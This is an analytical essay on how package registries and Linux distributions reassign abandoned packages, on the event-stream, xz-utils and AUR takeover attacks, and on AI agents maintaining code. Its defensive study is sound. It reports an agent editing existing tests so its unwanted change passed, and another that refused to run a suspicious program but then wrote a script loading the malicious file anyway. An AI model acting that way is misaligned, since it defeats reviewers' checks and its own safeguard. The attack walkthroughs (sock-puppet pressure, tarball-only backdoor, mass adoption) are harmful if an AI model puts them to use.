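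A successful candidate receives the whole project, including its old releases. These stay on PyPI unless the new owner deletes them, according to a reply in *The fate of artifacts after a PEP 541 transfer?*, and deleting them could break programs whose lockfiles require those exact versions. PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old, so the new owner has to publish any fix to an older release as a new version. *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days* attributes this restriction to the risk of attackers poisoning old versions.

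If a candidate meets the requirement to show improvements on a fork by publishing a security fix, attackers can study the fix for the whole six weeks. The candidate could instead show other improvements and keep the security fix private until the transfer, but the rules contain no instruction to do so.

### Why npm and crates.io stopped mediating

npm once offered something close to what PyPI does. The procedure in npm's old manual was to look up the author's address, write to them with a copy to npm's support staff, and wait a few weeks, after which the staff would settle the matter. The manual's examples included a bug fix that the author never dealt with. npm later ran a four-week mediation process, which it suspended in February 2021 after a mistaken transfer.

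npm's *Dispute Resolution* page now rules out any claim based on inactivity. Someone can still ask for a name that is misleading, infringes a trademark or belongs to a package with no genuine function. npm may refuse even a valid claim if transferring the name would endanger the packages that depend on it. The company with the parser patch therefore has no valid claim, because the library works and its owner is only inactive.

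In 2024 the crates.io team stopped trying to contact package owners for people who couldn't reach them, mainly to save time. As the registry grew, it held more abandoned packages and the team received more of these requests, few of which succeeded. The team now declines them and tells people to pick a different name. It admitted that some useful transfers would no longer happen and that it did not know how many.

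The team considered two alternatives. A button for requesting a package through the website would have kept owners' addresses private, but a mob could have used it to harass an owner, and the team was not sure users had agreed to receive such messages. A separate committee could have judged the claims, but the team expected the committee's members to become overworked and burn out as well.

The security argument for refusing transfers is stronger than the workload argument, since PyPI has shown that a paid specialist can handle most of the work. A registry can hardly predict how a stranger will use control of a name over several years. But leaving a name with an absent owner is also risky. The maintainer who inherited Foord's package filed his request after learning that Foord's domain had expired and was up for auction. A buyer could have received email sent to that domain and tried to reset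 the passwords for Foord's accounts. PyPI now periodically checks for expired domains to guard against this.

Some smaller registries still appoint new maintainers. CPAN's administrators will make a volunteer co-maintainer when the author "has entirely disappeared", provided the volunteer respects the author's work and design. Hackage's administrators will do so after the volunteer has tried to reach the maintainer and announced the plan publicly. In a notice on a Haskell mailing list, Janus (2026) reported trying to contact the maintainer of several libraries on GitHub and explained that the libraries needed updating for newer dependencies. Janus promised to take them over in six weeks, and anyone on the list could object in the meantime. Hex, the registry for Elixir and Erlang, also has a policy on abandoned packages. Its *Naming Dispute Policy* refers to that policy but states that the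 registry is unlikely to transfer the name of a user or organisation.

### Orphaned packages in Linux distributions

An orphaned package is one that a distribution or registry has formally marked as having no maintainer. Most Linux distributions have a routine for finding a new maintainer.

Debian reassigns packages through its public bug tracker. A maintainer who wants to leave files a request for adoption and usually keeps working until a successor appears. A maintainer who leaves at once orphans the package, and Debian's quality assurance group becomes the listed maintainer. A volunteer then files a notice of intent to adopt it. Debian also has a team that follows up in stages with maintainers who have stopped responding and, as a last step, orphans all their packages. A package can therefore become available without any action by its maintainer.

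Debian also has a salvage procedure for a package whose maintainer can still be reached but neglects it. A volunteer files a notice of intent to salvage the package, which gives the maintainer a chance to object. PyPI has no similar procedure, because owners who can be reached keep their projects even if they neglect them.

In Fedora, an orphaned package belongs to a placeholder user named "orphan", and any Fedora packager can claim it by pressing a button. If nobody claims it within six weeks, Fedora retires it by adding a file named dead.package to the package's repository. Because of this deadline, either somebody takes responsibility for the package or Fedora stops shipping it, a decision that language registries never have to make.

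The Arch User Repository is more permissive. It holds build scripts written by Arch Linux users, separate from the distribution's official packages. Arch will grant another user's request to orphan a package if its maintainer has been silent for two weeks, and grants the request automatically if the package has been flagged out of date for 180 days. Any registered user could then adopt the package, and in June 2026 an attacker used this rule to add malware to more than four hundred orphaned packages.

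CRAN, the registry for the R programming language, resembles a distribution in this respect. It puts ORPHANED in a package's maintainer field, and anyone may then take over the package without the previous maintainer's consent. So a language registry can work this way, but npm and crates.io have chosen not to.

### Shared property and first publishers

The two approaches differ because distributions treat a package as belonging to the community, with the maintainer as its current caretaker, while most language registries treat a name as belonging to whoever published under it first. PyPI falls between the two. Langa based its transfer rules on the principle that the index serves the community, whose needs can sometimes outweigh one person's claim to a name, but the rules still protect any owner who replies.

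It is reasonable for a registry to demand more proof than a distribution before reassigning a package. A distribution's package is normally a copy of somebody else's software with instructions for building it. If Debian gives a package to a new maintainer, the original author still has their repository and registry account and can release whatever they like. But when PyPI reassigns a name, the original author loses their usual way of reaching users.

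Like Gentoo's fix for PyCrypto, a new Debian maintainer's work does not reach people who install the package from a language registry.

### Publishing one fix without taking over

The company in the parser example wants to publish six changed lines without owning the library, answering its users' questions or deciding what goes into version 2. But the large programming-language registries have no procedure for releasing a single version under a name that belongs to someone else.

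PyPI's rules cover almost exactly this situation. In one of Langa's examples, a user proposes bug fixes and the owner never publishes a new release. The user cannot take over the name for that reason, even if the owner agreed to make a release or the fixes are already in the project's repository. If the owner is unreachable, the user can apply for the name but must show a willingness to maintain the project. The rules allow a project to be transferred or removed, but they do not provide for PyPI's staff to publish a corrected version themselves.

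More limited permissions exist, but an owner has to grant them. RubyGems' *How to add or remove owners to your gem* describes a maintainer role whose holders can publish new versions and withdraw old ones but cannot add or remove people. PyPI's upload permission, which Foord had given his successor, is similar. Either would suit an outside contributor better than full ownership, although the holder can still publish any code and any number of versions. CPAN is more open, because any user can upload a module under a name that is already in use. However, its index lists only uploads by the module's recognised maintainers, so people who install through the index would not receive a stranger's corrected copy, even though it would be on the servers.

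Distributions can handle a single fix much more easily. Homebrew, a package manager mainly for macOS, keeps its package definitions in a shared repository, as do nixpkgs and conda-forge. Anyone can propose a patch to a definition as a pull request, and a reviewer merges it without any keys or accounts changing hands. In Debian, a developer can publish a corrected version of a colleague's package through a non-maintainer upload, which leaves the colleague in charge.

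A language registry that wanted to do the same would need staff who could judge a patch to software they had never seen. If the patched version broke some of the packages that depend on it, the contributor would have no right to publish another fix. Someone would have to remain available after the release, which is a large part of what a maintainer does.

These difficulties are real, but they are a weaker argument for PyPI's present rules, which can give a stranger permanent control of a package name. A reviewer can read six changed lines in a few minutes but can't review the releases a new owner will make over the next five years. For small, well-tested security fixes, a one-time release would probably be safer than transferring ownership. It would be harder to justify for a large patch or a flaw that will need several rounds of fixes. Some new organizations plan to publish fixes as forks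 instead.

### What an agent or its operator would have to prove

An agent could produce nearly all the evidence that PyPI requires. It can write to the owner, open an issue, wait, improve a fork and explain why a new name would not do. Candidates use PyPI's request form to give a username, their reasons, links to the repositories, a record of their attempts at contact, and whether they plan to maintain the package or replace it. The form has no field for the candidate's legal name, employer or experience. The fork is the only evidence of competence. It used to be moderately good evidence, because improving a stranger's code took time and some understanding. When an agent can do that work for very little money, a good fork is much weaker evidence about the person who will control the package.

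A PyPI account must belong to a human. PyPI's *Terms of Service* (2025) forbid registering accounts with bots or other automated methods. They still allow some older machine accounts, which people set up for automated tasks before PyPI offered upload tokens and organisation accounts, but they hold the human owner responsible for what those accounts do. An operator would therefore normally register personally and give the agent an upload token, a credential that lets software publish on the account's behalf. The account holder is responsible to PyPI for everything that happens under the account. The terms do not mention AI agents, and they don't specify how closely the human must supervise automated publishing or whether anyone must read a release before it is published.

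PyPI also may not know who that human is. An individual with a free account must provide a username and a valid email address, but a real name is optional. PyPI (2026) has tightened its checks on the reputation of email addresses and rejects disposable ones, which makes mass registration harder but does not identify anyone. In Bovens's terms, PyPI can question the account holder and impose a consequence by closing the account, which may be the only consequence for an operator who used a pseudonym.

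PyPI's *Acceptable Use Policy* also prohibits fake accounts, "automated inauthentic activity" and excessive automated bulk activity. An operator whose agents created dozens of false identities would clearly break it. The policy is less clear about an honest operator who wants to repair several hundred abandoned packages, because it sets no numerical limit on automated activity. Staff time is a more immediate limit. PyPI handled about ten name requests a week in 2025, so an operator with working forks of 1,000 abandoned packages could take up all of that capacity for about two years by requesting the original names.

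Other registries have fewer rules that apply to AI agents. RubyGems' *Terms of Service* (2025) require an email address and truthful information, and make each user responsible for all activity under their account, but contain no rule on automated accounts. npm's dispute page has no such rule either, but it excludes claims for inactive names, so an agent's operator could get control only by persuading the owner. CPAN requires a newcomer to respect the author's design, which does concern the quality of future work, but an administrator can only judge afterwards whether the newcomer has done so.

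The distributions differ most in what they check about a new maintainer. Debian gives full upload rights only to people whose identity existing developers have confirmed and who have passed a skills review. Other volunteers can maintain packages, but at first a sponsor has to inspect and upload their work. New Fedora packagers also need a sponsor, so only vetted people can use the button for claiming an orphaned package. These checks test the person, not how each later change is made, so an operator could pass them and then use an agent for the work. In the AUR, anyone with an account could adopt an orphaned package. Deutel (2026) reported in *Malicious commits* that the day after he gave up a package, he found that a new user had adopted it and added a malicious script under his name.

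The Rust Project's *Rust crate ownership policy* directly addresses automated publishing, but it covers only the packages that the project itself produces. Bot accounts may publish these packages, but a team must own each one. A bot can then make a release without having sole control of the package, and there are people to ask when the release goes wrong. crates.io does not impose this rule on other users' packages.

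## Attackers who took over packages as new maintainers

Some attackers have gained control of packages the way an honest volunteer would, by offering to help or by filling a vacancy under the registry's rules. Three cases have detailed first-hand records. The maintainers of event-stream (in 2018) and xz-utils (between 2021 and 2024) chose successors who turned out to be attackers. In June 2026, attackers adopted hundreds of packages that had no maintainer, which the rules of the Arch User Repository (AUR) allowed.

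### event-stream

event-stream is a JavaScript library for processing data piece by piece. Dominic Tarr wrote it about seven years before the attack, when npm was still small, as he recalled in an interview with the podcast Changelog. By 2018 he had not used it for years, but other developers were downloading it about two million times a week. A stranger with the username right9ctrl emailed him and offered to maintain it, and Tarr handed it over. According to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, right9ctrl had made a series of useful contributions first.

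In his *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018), Tarr explained that npm developers had commonly shared publish rights with contributors since the registry's early days. He compared maintaining a popular package to his promotion from dishwasher to cook, which brought much more responsibility and fifty cents more an hour, but he wrote that a maintainer gets no raise at all. He got nothing from keeping event-stream, so he had little reason to investigate someone who wanted to take it over.

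npm let owners transfer packages without anyone else's approval, so nobody else had a chance to object. On 9 September 2018 the new maintainer published version 3.3.6, which added a dependency on flatmap-stream. Only the last digit of the version number had changed, so projects whose manifests allowed bug-fix updates could install this release too. The copy of flatmap-stream on npm contained code that was not in its public repository, and CNCF points out that no rule required the two to match.

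Everyone who installed the new version could receive the malicious code, but it targeted only Copay, a Bitcoin wallet app. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that the code stole the private keys of Copay users with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Copay first said that no release contained the code, then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 did.

A developer discovered the attack while investigating an odd warning from nodemon, a programming tool. npm's security team learned of it on 26 November, eleven weeks after the dependency first appeared. Tarr could not withdraw the release because he no longer had publish rights. npm removed the malicious versions and took ownership of event-stream, and Tarr suggested two developers to maintain it. Tarr had to explain himself in public even though he no longer controlled the package. right9ctrl, known only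 by that username, gave no explanation.

Several people quoted in *Popular NPM Package Compromised* (2018) blamed Tarr for trusting a stranger. *stamping on eventstream* uses a method from safety engineering that examines the whole system instead of looking for a single root cause. That approach fits the facts better, because after Tarr's decision nobody else had to approve anything before the code reached people's wallets. Felix Krause, a developer also quoted in the 2018 collection, described the attack as a few steps that anyone could repeat, starting with finding popular but inactive libraries.

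### How "Jia Tan" became a maintainer of xz-utils

XZ Utils, or xz, is a set of tools and a library for compressing data, and most Linux distributions include it. Lasse Collin maintained it alone. It mattered to server security because of a little-known dependency. OpenSSH, a program administrators use to log in to servers remotely, does not itself use xz, but Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora had modified their copies in a way that also loaded xz's library.

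Someone using the name Jia Tan opened a GitHub account in 2021 and began sending patches to the xz project that autumn. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes the attacker as "a diligent, effective contributor" for more than two years. The contributions were real improvements, and Jia Tan eventually became the project's second most active contributor.

In the spring of 2022, two apparent users began to complain on the project's mailing list. Jigar Kumar objected that patches were waiting too long and called for a new maintainer, and Dennis Ens also pressed Collin to hand over some of the work. Collin replied that he had not lost interest but that his "ability to care has been fairly limited", mostly because of long-term mental health problems. In the same message, which the security company Dubex (2024) quotes in a presentation, he said that Jia Tan had been helping him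 privately and might take on a bigger role. Collin later wrote that he had long considered finding a co-maintainer or a successor. That person would need skill, time and a lasting interest in the project, he wrote, and Jia Tan appeared to have all three.

The complaints were probably part of the attack. *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor* notes that neither account has turned up anywhere outside discussions of xz, and that their email addresses had a similar format. Nobody has established who ran the accounts. Collin had little reason to be suspicious at the time, since real users also complain to volunteers about slow progress.

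Jia Tan gained control in steps. In September 2022, Jia Tan was already outlining the next release, and by the end of December could merge changes directly. In 2023, Jia Tan also began publishing releases. But Collin explains in *xz backdoor*, a statement he published as Larhzu, that only he had access to the project's main website and the repositories on its own server, while Jia Tan had access to the parts on GitHub and to one subdomain.

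Only Collin could have refused Jia Tan as a maintainer, and he was careful by the standards of volunteer projects. Jia Tan got direct write access about fourteen months after submitting a first patch, and the first malicious release came roughly fourteen months after that. The distributions' packagers could decline a release, but they had no say in who made the releases.

### The files that differed from the source

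xz, like many older projects written in C, published each version as an archive of files called a tarball. The maintainer prepares this archive and normally includes some generated build files that are not in the repository, so a difference between the two does not by itself look suspicious. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which Jia Tan created and signed in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor that relied on this difference.

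Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that one part of the backdoor was only in the release archives, from which distributions such as Debian built their packages. The public repository also contained most of the hidden code, in a form that a reviewer would not have recognised as code, but it lacked the step that activated it. A provenance attestation could have exposed such a mismatch between the archives and the repository, but it would not have helped if Jia Tan had put the whole backdoor in the repository.

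The backdoor could have let the attacker run commands on an affected server through the remote login service. Few people had received it before it was discovered, because distributions had mostly included the two versions only in pre-release editions.

Andres Freund, a software engineer, was using one of these, Debian's development edition. Over several weeks he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and that a tool for finding memory errors was producing unexpected reports. A login attempt that the server was bound to reject took 0.8 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. He traced the extra half second to xz. At first he thought somebody had tampered with Debian's copy, but the fault was in the upstream files. In his report he stressed that he was not a security researcher.

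The Intercept (2024) wrote that Freund had averted a large-scale security catastrophe. That is a fair judgement, since the affected versions would in time have reached the stable editions that run on many servers. But he caught the attack only because he was curious about a half-second delay. The files had been public for about five weeks, and none of the distributions that had imported them had raised an alarm.

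People who find a flaw usually report it privately to the maintainer. A maintainer seemed to be responsible for this one, so Freund instead wrote to Debian's security team and then to a private mailing list for Linux distributions. One distribution informed CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Freund published his findings on 29 March.

GitHub suspended the repository and both maintainers' accounts, and restored Collin's account on 2 April. In a message that Walton (2024) quotes in the same mailing-list thread, Bjoern Franke pointed out that the project's own server still had a copy and that Collin expected to make a clean release. Collin's sole access to that server was now valuable, because the attacker had never been able to touch the copy there. But Collin, who had needed help with his workload, now had to review two years of the attacker's changes.

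### The Arch User Repository

The AUR's rules let anyone who adopted an orphaned package change its build script immediately, without the former maintainer's agreement or a review before the change reached users. Arch tells users that the collection is unsupported and that they should read each script themselves. In a forum thread about the attack, a user who had some of the affected packages installed wrote, "I definitely got too used to not checking carefully."

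On 11 June 2026, Kusoneko (2026) wrote to the AUR mailing list that the newest maintainer of alvr, a tool for streaming virtual reality, had made it install npm packages, although alvr has nothing to do with npm. At about the same time, darthvader (2026) started the forum thread *multiple malicious AUR updates*, where he reported a series of automatic emails about changes to packages he used to contribute to. New accounts with random names had taken over those packages. Another participant found that a new account had adopted a package he had orphaned years earlier. These former contributors were among the first to notice the takeovers, but they had given up the power to stop them.

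By the next day, attackers had taken over more than 400 packages, according to The Hacker News' *Over 400 Arch Linux AUR Packages Hijacked to Deploy Infostealer* (2026). Anyone who built one of them could receive a program that stole passwords and other developer secrets. Arch's official packages, which only vetted people can change, were not affected.

Volunteer moderators banned the accounts and removed the changes, in one case about thirty minutes after the takeover. npm removed the malicious packages that the scripts installed, but the attackers switched to new ones. On 12 June Jonathan Grotelüschen (2026), who was helping with the clean-up, announced that the team had deleted every malicious change that it knew of, and linked to an incomplete list of affected packages. Deleting the changes protected new users but removed evidence from the packages' histories. Several people in the forum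 thread complained that they could no longer tell whether a version they had installed was malicious. *AURpocalypse now*, the Linux news site LWN's report on the attack, describes the number of compromised users as unclear.

The total number of hijacked packages kept rising. iTnews' *Arch Linux halts package adoptions after malware hijacking wave* reports more than 1,500 for June, while Coughlan counted more than 1,900 between 9 and 17 June (*Atomic Arch*, 2026). If Coughlan's starting date is right, the first takeovers went unreported for two days.

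Arch Linux's *Active AUR malicious packages incident* warned that users might be unable to create accounts, update packages or adopt them while staff worked on a permanent solution. Arch closed registration in mid-June and reopened it on 13 July with new restrictions on accounts. FOSS Force's *New Attack Puts Arch’s AUR Into Lockdown… Again* (2026) quotes an LWN journalist who called these restrictions minor and apparently ineffective. By 30 July attackers were again adopting orphaned packages, at least 27 of them, and opening new accounts whenever Arch banned the old ones. Arch responded by disabling adoption altogether.

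Linuxiac's *Arch Linux Disables AUR Package Adoption Amid Malicious Takeovers* notes that existing maintainers could still update their packages. Users could also still upload new ones, so attackers didn't need to adopt a package to distribute malware. *Fake Arch Linux AUR packages exploit typos to run malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in October attackers uploaded malicious packages with names resembling those of two popular tools, yay and paru.

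### What a better check on the newcomer would have caught

If Tarr had asked for a real name or a record of work on other projects, right9ctrl might have given up or invented the answers. Arch could have made new accounts wait before adopting packages. In the debate that followed Twoja-Stara's *Proposal* (2026) to make the AUR read-only, one user suggested a minimum account age of seven days. He acknowledged that a patient attacker would wait. The rule would still have slowed the June attack, in which people replaced banned accounts with new ones within hours.

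Neither measure would have stopped Jia Tan, who did excellent work for more than two years before adding malicious code. Another Arch user proposed that moderators review each new maintainer's first ten or so changes, or everything from their first thirty days. He argued that this would take no more of the moderators' time than removing malware afterwards. A third user objected that attackers would behave well until the moderators approved them and then publish the malicious change, which is essentially what happened with xz.

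The attacks also differed in how easy they were to notice. The Arch attackers made similar changes to hundreds of packages at once, and people who knew those packages noticed something was wrong. Jia Tan spent years on one package and hid the change well. So far, attackers have had to choose between taking over many packages quickly and staying hidden.

### Whether agents make takeovers cheaper

Nothing in the first-hand reports of the Arch attack points to an AI model. darthvader concluded that whoever was responsible had "clearly automated the whole takeover process", and the speed of the adoptions supports him, but an ordinary script can adopt packages from a list and add the same few lines to each. The method is also older than today's agents. In July 2018, *Malware found in the Arch Linux AUR repository* (corbet, 2018) relayed a report that a user called xeactor had modified an orphaned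 AUR package, acroread, so that it installed malware. Takeovers already required very little effort under the AUR's rules, so agents could not have made them much easier.

Agents could make much more difference to an attack like the one on xz, which mainly required skilled labour. The attacker had to understand compression code, write patches that an expert would accept, and answer emails for over two years to gain control of one project. An agent could do much of this work, and a single operator could run many fake contributors at once, along with fake users who complain that the maintainer is too slow.

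Agents already write patches that maintainers accept, and in early 2026 an agent under the name Kai Gritun was building up a record of contributions to open-source projects. No publicly known takeover has involved an agent that earned a maintainer's trust, received publish rights and then used them to distribute malware. It is reasonable to worry about this, but the three cases are not evidence that it has happened.

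Attackers who use agents would still have to wait months for a cautious maintainer to share access. Running many false identities also leaves more traces, such as the similar email addresses in the xz case, and a single discovery could expose all the identities. Defenders can use agents too, for example to compare each release with its source, a tedious task that nobody had done for xz.

The clearest change is that a maintainer can learn less about a newcomer from good work. Collin reasonably treated more than a year of useful patches as a sign of commitment, because few people would put in that much effort without caring about the project. Patches are weaker evidence of commitment when an agent can produce them with little human effort, and so is the fork that PyPI asks candidates to show.

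### The cost of refusing newcomers

Most people who offer to take over a package are probably honest, although nobody has counted the exceptions. Avelino and colleagues found that people who revived deserted projects most often did so because they used the software themselves. npm's *The security risks of changing package owners* compares event-stream with koa-router, which its maintainer had put up for sale. That handover looked worse than Tarr's handover of event-stream. npm told the maintainer that the sale broke its terms, but the package went to a new owner anyway, and npm knew of no malicious code in it afterwards. The circumstances of a handover can therefore make a safe transfer look risky or a risky one look safe.

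Refusing every newcomer would have stopped all three attacks, but it would also leave serious flaws like those Nesbitt found unfixed in packages whose owners have gone. In the AUR, orphaned packages can stay available for years. A user in *AUR garbage collection / orphan deletion requests*, a thread on a related distribution's forum, noted that many had remained after several of the repository's clean-up days. While adoption was disabled, volunteers could not take over any of them.

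Suppose 1,000 strangers offer to take over packages and two of them are attackers. A check that stops one attacker but also turns away a fifth of the honest volunteers would leave about 200 packages without a maintainer. That would be worth it for a library that most servers rely on, but for 200 small utilities it might do more harm than good.

Registries should therefore check newcomers more strictly when a package has more users. Krause's steps suggest that attackers also prefer such packages, so the share of dishonest offers is probably higher there. But the number of direct users is a poor measure of importance, so a registry would have to count indirect dependents as well. Coughlan found that the packages hijacked in June were orphaned or dead ones that other, still popular packages listed as dependencies.

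A stricter check would not necessarily drive honest people away. One participant in the Arch debate, who had adopted several abandoned packages, including a widely used one, wrote that he would not have minded asking for approval each time, but he worried that requests might overwhelm the moderators. On the day of the attack, jay (2026), in *Arch User Repository compromise*, suggested an arrangement that would take less work to SlackBuilds, a similar collection for the Slackware distribution. Administrators who were unsure about a new maintainer's submission, or had no time to check it properly, could ask everyone on the mailing list to look at it.

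Requiring approval before adoption would have stopped many of the Arch takeovers, but it would not have changed Collin's view of Jia Tan, whom he already trusted. Protecting against a patient attacker means checking the releases themselves, including those from maintainers with years of good work. If a project has only one maintainer, someone outside the project has to check them.

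## How agents maintain packages and how their changes are checked

Agents can now do almost all the technical work of maintaining a package, including reviewing each other's changes. People still decide what a package should do, and in most projects they also decide what goes into a release. Nearly all the evidence on how well this arrangement works comes from projects with active maintainers, who could reject a bad change or repair it later. An abandoned package has no one to do either unless the agent's operator takes on that role.

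### Ben Balter's plugin

As a student in 2011, Ben Balter wrote WP Document Revisions, a plugin that adds document storage and version tracking to WordPress websites. More than 2,000 sites run it, including the intranet of the UK Ministry of Justice. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) reports that he made seven commits in 2023 and four in 2024, and that the plugin once went 14 months without a release. In 2026, up to 7 November, the plugin had 756 commits, more than in any earlier year. Agents working for Balter made 478 of them, and his co-maintainer, Neil James, made 138. The remaining 140 came from other contributors and from bots that update dependencies.

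Balter had stayed away because each time he returned, it took him an evening to catch up before he reached the work he enjoyed. Agents took over the catching up. He had long put off replacing the plugin's code in CoffeeScript, a language that has fallen out of use, and he writes that four failed attempts taught him how to work with an agent. He reads every diff, the line-by-line record of what a change adds and removes, and says this takes minutes. Faults still get into the plugin. Its *Changelog* lists a fix for a crash caused by a type definition but doesn't record whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty line.

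The plugin is good evidence that agents can bring back a maintainer who has become inactive. It is weaker evidence about abandoned packages, because the plugin was never abandoned and someone who could publish a release was always reachable. James had worked on it since 2017, and each of the two releases in 2024 went out on the day a developer at the ministry asked for it.

### Finding and reproducing flaws

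An agent searching for flaws reads the source code, guesses which inputs the code might mishandle, and tries to build a demonstration, such as a file that crashes the program. This now takes so little effort that the resulting reports can overwhelm the people who receive them. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, while some projects now get hundreds at once, often from people who can't answer questions about them. A GNOME developer wrote in *Please Do Not Ban AI-Assisted Issue Reports* (2026) that most AI-generated reports are now quite good, although bad ones remain a problem.

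Someone then has to check which findings are real. Microsoft (2026) describes a vulnerability-finding system, codenamed MDASH, some of whose engineers came from the team that won a US government contest for automated bug-finding and repair. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than one finding in twenty became a report. The rest were not necessarily false, since this kind of checking also removes duplicates and trivial bugs.

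Project Glasswing has produced a much larger public record. The AI company Anthropic launched it in April 2026 and used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of flaws, including those found by its other models.

| Stage | Findings on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
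| Findings that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Findings that maintainers received | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Six outside firms reproduce the findings, judge their severity and write the reports. They had reviewed 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94% of those. Maintainers of 680 projects received 5,087 findings, of which the firms had reviewed 1,862. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, without the same check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

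By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. The share was similar in May, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that 75 of 530 serious flaws had been patched. Anthropic attributed the low figure in May partly to timing, because the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw had barely started. Timing explains less of the November figure, although new reports are still going out. Anthropic's other explanation, that maintainers are overloaded, fits the November figure better. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report them more slowly.

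The number of patches is approximate. Writing for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's detailed ledger of findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. In September the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger showed 202. Anthropic also defines "patched" in two ways. The dashboard describes patches as fixes that maintainers have created and released, while Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) requires only that a patch has landed, which could mean that it is in the repository but not in a release.

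Reproducing a crash shows that a particular input triggers it, but an attacker may have no way to deliver that input, or the project may never have promised to handle it safely. Garrity found that among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos Preview and judged three to be false, one an ordinary bug and one a vulnerability. Garrity also doubts the confirmation rate because the ledger had more withdrawn entries than fixed ones. That is weak evidence, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits and refiles its details.

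The projects with public advisories include Wireshark, LibreOffice and PostgreSQL, all of which have active maintainers. Abandoned packages would do worse because an absent owner will not act on even an accurate report, and nobody else can say with authority how the package was supposed to behave.

Reproduction also means running unfamiliar code. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which a coding agent refused to run a suspicious program from an archive. The agent then wrote its own small Python script in the same folder, and the script loaded a malicious file from the archive that had the same name as a standard Python module. An operator who points agents at hundreds of neglected packages should therefore run them on machines that hold no passwords or publishing tokens.

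### Writing the patch

Microsoft (2026) describes in detail an agent's patches to dotnet/runtime, the core of its .NET programming platform, which a paid team of experts maintains. Between May 2025 and March 2026, the team had GitHub's Copilot coding agent open 878 pull requests. One day in October, an engineer used his phone to assign the agent more than 20 old issues. For one of them, the agent traced a subtle bug in the search-pattern engine and fixed it with a single line. The engineer reviewed the fix in five minutes and estimated that finding the bug himself would have taken hours, perhaps a day. Another task, to switch an internal function to a Windows cryptography library, ran to more than 20 commits before somebody closed it. He concluded that the agent was excellent at well-specified changes and relatively poor at designing solutions.

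A fifth of the issues with a recorded source that the team gave the agent were more than two years old. That is encouraging for neglected packages, where much of the work is a backlog of known problems. Agents have also written security fixes for other people's projects. Google says its CodeMender agent contributed 72 of them between April and October 2025 (cited in Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, was sceptical of AI patches at first but later called some of them "pretty good" (Zemlin, 2026, *Introducing Project Glasswing*).

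Agents are less reliable than humans at choosing dependency versions. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) compared the versions that each selected in popular GitHub projects. Agents picked a version with a known vulnerability in 2.5% of cases and humans in 1.6%. The agents' bad choices were also harder to fix. 36.8% of them required moving to a new major version, which may break existing code, compared with 12.9% for humans. One cause is that an agent may recall an outdated version number from its training data. *YUL* (2026) presents a tool that looks up each dependency in the registry and allows the agent to specify only the latest release.

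Updating a dependency can also require changes to the package's own code. Bots such as Dependabot mostly change the version number and leave the code changes to a person. To test whether agents can make these changes, *Update from Hell* (2026) selected 203 upgrades from 4,660 pull requests by such bots. In each one, somebody had to repair the source code before merging. The maintainers of these projects completed the upgrades, but in an abandoned package such upgrades go undone until the package no longer works with current versions of other software.

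*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents often duplicate logic that the project already has. If that logic contains a bug, a later maintainer may fix the original and miss the copy. Reviewers in the study responded neutrally or positively to the duplicated code, so review did little to prevent it.

### Tests that repeat the patch's mistake

Agents usually add a test with each patch. The test should fail on the old code and pass on the new code, which shows that the patch changes the behaviour its author meant to change. Passing the existing test suite shows that the behaviour earlier developers chose to test still works. Small neglected packages may have few tests, so a pass there is weaker evidence than a pass in dotnet/runtime.

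If the same agent writes the patch and the test, a misunderstanding can end up in both. Suppose the agent in the parser example blames the endless loop on empty labels, makes the parser reject them, and adds a test that checks for an error when a label is empty. The loop is gone and every test passes. But the patch breaks any dependent programs that use empty labels, and the new test will fail if someone later makes the parser accept them again.

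At Microsoft, someone opened an issue proposing that .NET reject certain odd search patterns it had always accepted. An AI agent made the change neatly, and when existing tests failed, it edited them to match. After that, a passing test suite was no evidence that the change was right. Because the engineer who reviewed the edits knew the project and looked at which tests had changed, he realised that they recorded a deliberate design decision, and he closed the pull request and the issue.

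A sensible rule for an abandoned package would let an agent add tests but require a person to approve any edit to an existing one. In merged pull requests on dotnet/runtime, tests made up 66% of the lines the agent added, compared with 50% in a sample of human pull requests. But the amount of test code is a poor guide to safety, because extra tests from the same author repeat the same assumptions.

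Tests that other people wrote are better evidence. The operator can install the patched version in a sample of dependents and run their test suites, which would reveal the empty-label problem if any suite used an empty label. If the suites pass, the patch doesn't break the behaviour they test. This check misses private code, and *Update from Hell* warns that existing test suites can fail to notice faults from an updated dependency. Even so, the results could help a fix spread. In a survey of 308 people who work on software security, reported in OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), the most common reason for postponing a fix was the risk of breaking something, at 28%.

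### Review before the merge

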